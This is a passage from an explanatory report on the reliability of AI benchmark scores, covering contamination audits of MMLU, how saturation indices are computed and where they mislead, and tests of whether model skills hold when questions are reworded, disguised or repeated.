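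A more recent experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows why a test with new questions should also be given to a clean model. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on those and 74% on 100 new ones. A clean model, which had not had this training, also did worse on the new questions, scoring 53% against 62.5% on the public ones. This suggests that about 10 points of the first model's 26-point drop came from the new questions being harder, and about 16 from memorisation.

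A fresh test can also miss part of the effect, because practice on a benchmark's questions may help with others of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples, including 500 close variants of questions from one half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. On the other half, which had no variants in the training data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. A new test in the style of MuSR would probably show the same gain, so scores would not drop from the old test to the new one. Whether this gain is inflation or learning depends on whether the skill carries over to other kinds of problem. The team tested this with a set of detective stories, but one of the three models scored close to chance on them, so the question remains open.

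### The March 2026 audit of MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU by searching the web, rewording questions and removing text. They conclude that contamination is pervasive and that nobody should take claims of superhuman performance on such tests at face value. The second conclusion is reasonable, but their figures support it only weakly.

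The web search covered nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all. It flagged a question if the top five results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 71 questions, or 13.8%. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, 67%, which is six of its nine questions. MMLU's questions came from free websites, so it isn't surprising that many are online. The search can't show which models trained on those pages.

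Reddy and Karmakar then estimate how much contamination raised scores:

estimated gain = accuracy × share flagged × 0.4 = 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The factor of 0.4 is a fixed assumption, not a measurement. With a factor of 0.1, the same data would give a gain of 1 point. Measuring the gain would have required comparing each model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

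In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded about 100 questions from six subjects. In one version, it described the main person or thing in the question instead of naming it, and the average score of six models fell by 7.0 points on this version.

| Model | Original questions (%) | Indirect versions (%) | Change (points) | Missing words restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 59.4 | +0.6 | 62.1 |
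| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 49.0 | −3.9 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 26.0 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 61.5 | −6.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 62.5 | −14.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 68.8 | −14.6 | 57.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2% on the original questions is almost certainly a scoring error. Guessing gives 25%, and DeepSeek reported 90.8% for the model on MMLU. The last column comes from the third experiment, in which models filled in a word missing from each question. DeepSeek-R1 restored none of the missing words in 513 questions, though any competent reader could guess some of them from context. The audit attributes this pattern to an unusual form of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning before its answer, and the software failed to find the answer at the end. Excluding the model changes the average drop only slightly, to 7.7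 points, but the error casts doubt on the rest of the scoring.

A second table, which breaks down the same results by subject, gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0. The two tables agree on the indirect versions, but the average for the originals is 61.5% in the first and 66.0% in the second. The discrepancy probably comes from GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores on the original questions, which are the only scores in the two tables that don't fit a test of 96 questions.

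Llama-3.3 and Qwen3 each lost about 14 questions, which is probably more than chance. But the audit doesn't mention any check that GPT-4o's versions were as clear as the originals and had the same answers. Readers also have to work out who or what an indirect description refers to, so people might lose points too. The drops were largest in law and ethics, which the audit links to high contamination. Yet none of the six subjects is among the 15 that the web search flagged most often.

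In the audit, 72.5% of questions triggered "memorization signals". A question counted if the model restored the missing word, or at least half the words of a missing wrong option. The audit treats success by chance as very rare, but a good reader can often do both without having seen the question, and the audit did not compare these results with results on new questions.

### Exams held after training

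A model can't have memorised an exam written after its training ended. The AIME is useful here because its problems are new every year. OpenAI gives o1's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, a few months before the 2024 exams, on which it scored 74%. GPT-5.2's perfect score on the 2025 AIME is weaker evidence, because OpenAI announced it about ten months after the problems became public. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competitions as soon as the problems came out. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, but the best models also did well on the new competitions.

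The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test, with six new problems each year that require full written proofs. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored full marks, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). According to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026), only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

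Memorised answers can't explain these results. The systems had no doubt trained on many older olympiad problems, but so had the contestants. However, the results cover only six problems a year in one subject, and companies are more likely to announce successes than failures. The results also don't show whether a model's score in law or medicine is inflated.

### How much contamination can explain

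A simple calculation shows how much memorisation it would take to produce a model's lead over people. Suppose a model only matches the human score on questions it hasn't seen, but gets every memorised question right. The share of the test it must have memorised is then:

share memorised = (model score − human score) / (100 − human score)

| Benchmark | Model score (%) | Human score (%) | Share memorised (%) |
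|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (o1) | 92.3 | 89.8 | 25 |
| MATH (o1) | 94.8 | 90 | 48 |
| GPQA Diamond (best average in 2025) | 93 | 81.2 | 63 |

Even ERNIE, the worst case that Qin and colleagues found, reproduced less than this from memory: 7% of MMLU, 35% of the main GPQA set and none of a 500-problem sample of MATH. Those figures are minimums, and training on close variants of the questions could raise scores further. Contamination could therefore plausibly explain the lead on MMLU, which also depends on an uncertain estimate of human performance. It is much less likely to explain all of the lead on GPQA Diamond.

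Contamination is an even poorer explanation for the first "superhuman" scores, on SQuAD in 2018, because Stanford kept the test questions secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate about as fast as public ones, which would be surprising if leaked questions were the main reason for rising scores.

Comparisons between models are more vulnerable to contamination, because a few points often decide the ranking and some developers' models are far more contaminated than others'. ERNIE led the other three base models by at least five points before the correction for leaked questions, but trailed all of them by more than six afterward.

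## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated, and why it happens quickly

A ranking of models means little if the test can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues rated 60 text-based benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated. That count depends heavily on one choice in their formula, and it includes at least one benchmark on which the best models score only about 79%. Even so, many benchmarks now stop being useful within a year or two, because models improve quickly, benchmark builders tend to choose questions only slightly too hard for current models, and scores bunch together as they approach 100%.

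### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart but are not yet near the ceiling.

A stagnated benchmark can become useful again. In slides for their paper, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Scores on it had bunched together, but they spread out again after a breakthrough in how models work.

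Saturation is often hard to tell from stagnation because nobody knows the exact ceiling, the highest score a model could achieve. Suppose the top five models all score about 79% on a programming test. If faulty grading software rejects correct answers to a fifth of the tasks, the ceiling is 80% and the benchmark is saturated. If 100% is achievable, the same scores mean stagnation, and a better model could still score higher.

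Benchmark scores have often risen again after a plateau. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. About half had results from fewer than three dates, too few to show a trend. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, the team grouped 1,079 curves of the best score over time by shape (some benchmarks have more than one measure). Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before jumping.

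Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons why a benchmark's scores stop rising: nobody has found a better method, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. A flat curve alone doesn't show which reason applies. Developers rarely submit current models to SuperGLUE, for example, so we can infer little about those models from its flat record.

### The saturation index, step by step

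Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation needs only the number of questions and the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models:

1. Take the square root of the number of questions, *n*. This is the effective size of the test.
2. Use the effective size to calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅. This is the typical size of a gap that chance would produce.
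3. Divide the actual gap by the standard error. The result is the normalised range, *R*.
4. Calculate the index, *S* = e^(−*R*²).

If the two models are tied, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to chance, the index falls towards 0. The team labels values of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything below 0.01 "very low".

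Take a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, on which the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90%. The effective size is √198 ≈ 14.1, and the rest follows:

standard error = √(0.93 × 0.07 / 14.1 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 14.1) ≈ 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points

*R* = 0.03 / 0.105 ≈ 0.29

*S* = e^(−0.29²) ≈ 0.92

The index puts this test in the "very high" group.

Akhtar and colleagues' formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index can't show whether there is still room above the top scores. For example, the top five models on LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, score around 79% and are within 1.1 points of each other, which gives an index of 0.99. MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, has a lower index of 0.92, even though its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The team describes LiveBench as stagnated but still counts it as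 very highly saturated. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include some that have only stagnated.

### How much the effective size matters

The usual formula for a standard error uses the full number of questions. In the example with 198 questions, using it reduces the standard error from 10.5 to 2.8 points, raises *R* to 1.07 and lowers the index from 0.92 to 0.32. The label changes from "very high" to "moderate", even though the models, questions and scores are the same.

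Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of questions because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full count, even a tiny gap on a very large test would produce a low index. The square root is a compromise between ignoring size and counting every question, and it doesn't follow from statistical theory. Under it, 198 questions count as 14, and 10,000 count as 100. Some extra allowance for error is reasonable, because leaderboards often combine scores from different prompts and grading software. But the team did not measure that extra error, and there is no reason to expect the square root to match it.

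To check how much the choice matters, the researchers recalculated the index with the full count. The benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be identical), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but not whether either is "highly" saturated.

The headline count is just as sensitive. Switching to the full count raises the index to the power of √*n*, which lowers it for every benchmark without an exact tie. A benchmark with an index below 0.9 and at least 12 questions would fall below 0.7, the threshold for "high". Only 14 of the 29 have an index of 0.9 or more, so at most about 14 could still be highly saturated with the full count, and probably far fewer.

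That doesn't make the lower count right, because the labels don't suit the full count either. If a benchmark's top five models were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the benchmark couldn't rank them, yet the gap between first and fifth would typically give an index of about 0.07, which counts as "low" saturation.

It is better to look at the gap itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the conventional standard, in which a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 198-question test, that threshold is about 5.5 points with the full count, so a three-point gap is too small to separate the two models under either version of the formula.

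The table applies this standard to five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss in detail. LiveCodeBench contains recent programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The last two columns use the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full count | Gap in standard errors |
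|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 | 8.7 |

Chance could explain the gaps on LiveBench and MATH-500, but probably not the gaps on the other three benchmarks. Picking the highest and lowest of five scores exaggerates the gap, so a fairer threshold here is about 2.7 standard errors. The gap on LiveCodeBench is only just above that, but the published index still lists it among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks.

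Comparing total scores also wastes information when the models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question, because models tend to find the same questions easy or hard. Suppose one model gets 184 of the 198 questions right and another gets 178. If the first is right on everything the second gets right, plus six more, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. If the first is right on 13 questions that the second misses, and the second is right on 7 that the first misses, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. Leaderboards usually publish only the totals, which are the same in both cases, so the index can't account for this difference.

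### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Among the 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues rate 42.9% of those less than two years old as highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference by age alone is not statistically significant, but when the team analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The 42.9% may be the more surprising figure, because it means that even new benchmarks often can't separate the top models.

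The finding about size comes partly from the formula. Because the index uses the number of questions to calculate the standard error, a larger test gets a lower index for the same scores. Top scores of 93% and 90% would give an index of 0.92 on a test with 198 questions, but 0.44 on one with 20,000. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, but this analysis isn't independent evidence of that.

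Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test questions private, but they count only eight private benchmarks in one version of their paper and four in another, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, we would expect two of eight private benchmarks to be saturated instead of four. But even if secrecy had no effect, chance would produce two or fewer about one time in seven. The claim in their slides that private tests have "no protective effect" is therefore too strong.

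Two other design choices also made no detectable difference. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options, and the 14 built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

Benchmarks written by experts may take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues present this as a finding in their abstract, but their analysis supports it less firmly. They report less saturation among expert-written benchmarks than among others of similar age, and they point to ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) as older benchmarks that still separate models. But the crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, and the researchers acknowledge that age may explain the difference. Experts may also write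 harder questions, in which case a crowdsourced test of equal difficulty might take just as long to saturate.

### Why scores bunch together near the top

Even if models keep improving at a steady rate, their scores on a fixed test will move closer together near 100%. The Rasch model from item response theory, which researchers also use to find suspect questions, shows why. Rearranging its formula gives the odds of a right answer, which are the probability of being right, *p*, divided by the probability of being wrong:

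*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(ability − difficulty)

Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The effect on the score depends on where the model starts. If all the questions are equally difficult, one unit of ability has these effects:

| Score before (%) | Odds before | Odds after | Score after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.7 | 73 | 23 |
| 80 | 4 | 10.9 | 92 | 12 |
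| 95 | 19 | 51.6 | 98 | 3 |
| 99 | 99 | 269 | 99.6 | 0.6 |

The same improvement that adds 23 points in the middle of the scale adds only three at 95%. The smaller gain is just as real, since the model's mistakes fall from 50 to 19 per 1,000 questions. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), an analysis of tests for robots, gives a similar example on a scale where doubling a system's capability doubles its odds of success. Doubling the odds raises a 50% success rate to 67%, but a 90% rate only to 95%.

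Chance variation also shrinks near the top, which partly makes up for the lost resolution. Near a score of *p*, a small difference in ability produces a score gap proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), while the standard error is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The gap therefore shrinks faster than the error. To distinguish two models of slightly different ability, a test needs about five times as many questions when they score around 95% as when they score around 50%, and about 25 times as many at around 99%.

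Converting scores into estimates of ability reverses the compression. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning in each task, reports that its ability scale stretches the differences at the top of the leaderboard. But the conversion also stretches the chance variation, so it adds no information about the models. On 198 equally difficult questions, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 0.14 units at a score of 50% and 0.33 units at 95%.

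A more detailed version of the theory can extract some extra information. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a model with a second number for each question, called discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A question with high discrimination reliably separates stronger models from weaker ones, so it counts for more in the estimate of ability. A question with a wrong answer in the key usually has low discrimination and counts for less. Weighting questions this way could keep a benchmark useful for longer, but only if a few of its questions still separate the leading models.

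### Why benchmarks reach the top so quickly

The most important cause is probably that models have been improving quickly at many kinds of task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula is similar to the one above, but it applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

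By one estimate, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models quickly go from failing most of them to solving most of them. Going from 10% to 90% requires a rise in capability of 4.4 divided by the slope. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, this would take two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4 and four years on one with a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues observe that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years.

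Progress may also have sped up. In the team's best fit, capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. At the later rate, the two years in the example would shrink to about 19 months. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. The scale also reduces each model's capability to a single number, although some models are relatively better at programming and others at interpreting images.

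Fast progress affects even tests designed to last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that in early 2026, leading models could reliably complete all but about a dozen tasks in a collection of long assignments from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Before that, no AI system could do many of the long tasks.

Benchmark builders also tend to choose questions that current models fail but that seem within reach. SuperGLUE and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded material that models could already handle. A test that is far too hard doesn't help compare models either, because every model scores near zero. On the benchmark with a slope of 4, a model that scores 12% at launch is only half a unit below the test's difficulty. At 0.55 units a year, the best score would reach 50% in 11 months and 88% in 22.

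Models improve while a benchmark is being built, which shortens its useful life. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the research engineer Tom Adamczewski describes working on MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its code. Adamczewski expected it to be very hard for AI systems, but models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gives GPQA as a more successful example. Its creators finished it in late 2023, and Burnham thinks it took about two years to become saturated, despite a large jump in scores when o1 appeared. Several experts reviewed each GPQA question, so the benchmark was slow and expensive to make.

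Repeated use of the same test is a third possible cause, even if developers never train on its questions. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and releases the one that scores highest on a 198-question test. The standard error of each score is about 2.1 points, so if the versions' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 93%. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual increase in score would be smaller. But developers make many such choices, and each one can move their scores a little closer to the maximum.

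The evidence for this cause is limited. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimisation against a fixed test bring scores together, which fits the link between age and saturation. But if that were the main cause, the most popular benchmarks should saturate fastest. After allowing for age, the team found that benchmarks whose papers had more citations were only slightly more saturated, and the difference was not statistically significant. How often companies used a benchmark in their reports also made little difference. The link with age could also arise because models have had more time to improve in general since an older benchmark was released, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

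Saturation was common before chatbots. Ott and colleagues found that scores on language benchmarks rose modestly until 2018, when a series of large gains began. From 2019 on, many of these benchmarks had no new record scores.

### Has the model mastered the task, or is the test too easy?

Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, that the test can no longer show how they differ, or both. If five calculators all score 100% on a test of long multiplication, they have mastered long multiplication, but the test can't show which would be best at calculus.

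The case that models have mastered a skill is strongest when the benchmark covers a narrow, clearly defined skill and the remaining errors come from mistakes in the answer key. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself, because on a valid test it can mean that models reliably do what the test was built to measure. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, similarly argues that even a benchmark that models have already saturated when it is released is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measured result.

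But models that tie near 100% on one benchmark often differ on others. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have both more or less mastered school competition problems of the kind in MATH-500, where they score 99.2% and 98.2%, a gap that chance could explain. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, o3 at a high reasoning setting is 0.25 units ahead of Claude Opus 4, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the average rate.

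*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers split questions in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity into an easy set, which the three strongest earlier models had all solved, and a hard set containing the rest. They then tried to predict how capable 16 newer models would be on the hard questions, using only their correct solutions to the easy ones. In the most accurate method, an AI judge compared pairs of solutions. Its average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

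Models that got the same easy questions right therefore still differed on harder ones, and their solutions contained signs of the difference. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the simple prediction ignored the fact that newer models are usually better. In mathematics and science, the method also did no better than the simple prediction in four of the ten periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025.

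An average can also hide differences between subjects. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of models on a version of MMLU that one team had run under consistent conditions. For each pair, Oh checked whether the leader's advantage was large relative to how much it varied between subjects, whether the leader won in more than 60% of subjects, and whether it would still lead if a fifth of the subjects were removed. Pairs among the top ten models failed these checks most often. Using all 57 subjects instead of as few as seven made little difference, so a longer test of the same kind would not necessarily produce a clear winner. The leading models have different strengths, and there may be no single correct ranking.

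Four checks help to show which reading fits a particular benchmark:

1. **Is the top score near the real ceiling?** If the leaders are tied at 79% and the answer key is sound, the benchmark has stagnated and the models have not mastered the task.
2. **Could chance explain the tie?** The answer should come from a question-by-question comparison where the individual answers are available. If one model is consistently better on the questions that still separate the leaders, the test has some resolution left.
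3. **What do the remaining errors have in common?** A model can score 98% and still fail every question of one type, if that type makes up 2% of the test. Scattered slips fit mastery better than a cluster of failures does.
4. **What happens on harder questions that need the same skill?** If the leaders separate, the old test was too easy to show the difference. If they still tie at a high score, they have probably mastered more of the skill than the old test covered.

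The last check is the most informative, but the new questions must be harder for the right reason. If mathematics problems are harder because they need more steps, they show whether a model that has mastered simple problems can also handle more complicated ones. They don't show this if they are harder only because they are badly worded or need a fact that few people know.

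## Testing whether the skill holds when questions change or repeat

A high score means more if it holds when the questions change slightly. In 2017, a single misleading sentence could cut a reading system's score on SQuAD by more than a third. In 2024, an irrelevant detail lowered the scores of OpenAI's leading models by 15 to 32 points on school-level word problems. The best models of late 2026 are much steadier but not fully reliable. On a Google test of elementary questions, the top five get 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they have to answer four related questions correctly four times each, they succeed 85.8% of the time on average, and nobody has measured how often people would succeed.

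### Early tests for shortcuts

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether SQuAD systems understood a passage or just looked for words that also appeared in the question. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. In one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system answered Elway before the sentence was added and Dean afterward.

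Software drafted these sentences by altering names, numbers and other words in the question and supplying a false answer. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the right answer. For each question, the researchers tried up to five sentences on a system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

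People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from keeping only the worst of several results. Someone who is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get five out of five only 77% of the time. The comparison is fairer when one added sentence is chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems averaged 46.6, a drop of almost 29.

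A simpler check is to withhold part of the material. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) shuffled the questions or replaced the passages with gibberish, then trained and tested systems on the altered data. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one system did better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short machine-generated stories, a system scored above 50% without the real question.

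SQuAD did well on this check. A system that scored 79.1 F1 on the real data scored 14.8 without the right question and 4.0 without the passage. Systems needed both, but Jia and Liang had shown that matching words between the two was often enough to find the answer, a shortcut this check does not detect.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a similar shortcut in entailment. In the training data for MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. They counted 2,158 examples that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. They then generated HANS, 30,000 sentence pairs in which the pattern gives the wrong answer half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", even though every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

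Four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on HANS when the shortcut worked. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked, so they probably weren't using it.

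When the team added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, most of the systems did very well on HANS. The same systems could learn to do without the shortcut, so it came largely from the training data. But the improvement didn't always extend to new kinds of sentence. When the team left certain passive sentences out of the extra training, BERT got every one of them wrong.

These systems had trained on thousands of examples written in the same way as the test, so they could learn its quirks. Today's general models are less likely to have those weaknesses. Researchers have since asked whether these models depend on having seen a version of the problem before.

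### New numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of GSM8K's word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000. In other versions they added clauses that made the problem longer, or a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

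| Model | Original problems (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two extra clauses (%) | Irrelevant detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The team concluded that language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. People still cite the study for that claim, but some of the three kinds of change support it much more strongly than others.

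The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. To test whether the drops were real, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. But a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.6 points, and Phi-3-mini's drop was 4.3 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argues for a test that allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under those assumptions, though they defend their own assumptions.

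The largest drop in their results, from 50.0% to 25.6% for the model Gemma-7b, is probably a copying error. The version of Gemma-7b tuned to follow instructions is listed with the same 25.6% and the same spread, although it scored only 33% on the original problems.

Długosz (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions of the problems tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. This explained four of the eight changes. The other four models differed in their weaknesses, which included losing track of which number belonged to what and making arithmetic mistakes.

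Extra clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model was imitating solutions. o1-preview's score hardly changed when the clauses were added.

Chance can't explain the drops caused by irrelevant details. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. The problem asks what he owes now, but also mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and got $261.90. In another, five of the kiwis that Oliver picks are smaller than average, and two models subtracted them from the total. The team also gave some models solved examples of the same problem without the irrelevant detail, but this didn't fix the errors.

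Some of these details might confuse people too. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. The published results don't include human scores, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models.

### Planning problems with the words disguised

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found models such as GPT-4 quite ineffective at it. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) disguised the puzzle by changing its vocabulary but keeping its rules, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "stack" became "overcome". A language model trained to plan solved none of the disguised problems, and its plans used the actions of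 ordinary Blocksworld instead.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder version of this test on newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, truck deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks. For the disguised versions, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Software checked each plan step by step, so a plausible but invalid plan scored nothing.

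| Model | Blocksworld, normal (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised | All domains, normal (of 360) | All domains, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5's drop from 21 to 12 in Blocksworld is just large enough to rule out chance, but its overall loss of 53 problems is clear evidence that it relied partly on the meaning of the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, solved 245 of the original problems and 231 of the disguised ones, a difference that could be chance. Its score on the disguised problems nearly matched that of the best conventional planning program in the study, which solved 234 with or without the disguise.

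Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have kept its score up by recognising familiar domains. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, so it may have remembered methods for solving them. But it lost seven problems in those four domains, the same number as in the four it never recognised.

### One right answer or right every time

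Benchmark scores usually count single tries, but someone who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right every time. Three measures separate these cases. Pass@1 is the rate of success on a single try, pass@k on at least one of *k* tries, and pass^k on all *k*. If each try has the same probability of success, *p*, and the tries are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

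With *p* = 0.97, the model almost certainly succeeds at least once in four tries, but it succeeds all four times only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. For sixteen tries, the figure is 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%. A small error rate on single answers can therefore become a large one over a long job.

Real repeated tries at the same question aren't independent. If a model always solves 97% of the questions and always fails the other 3%, its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 97%. Comparing the measures shows whether a model occasionally fails many questions or fails the same few every time.

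### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere at Google published in November 2026, applies the stricter measure to questions meant to be easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that need the same skill but differ in details such as names, wording or layout. In the neon-sign family, one of the other questions asks for the colour of every vowel in a phrase. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image.

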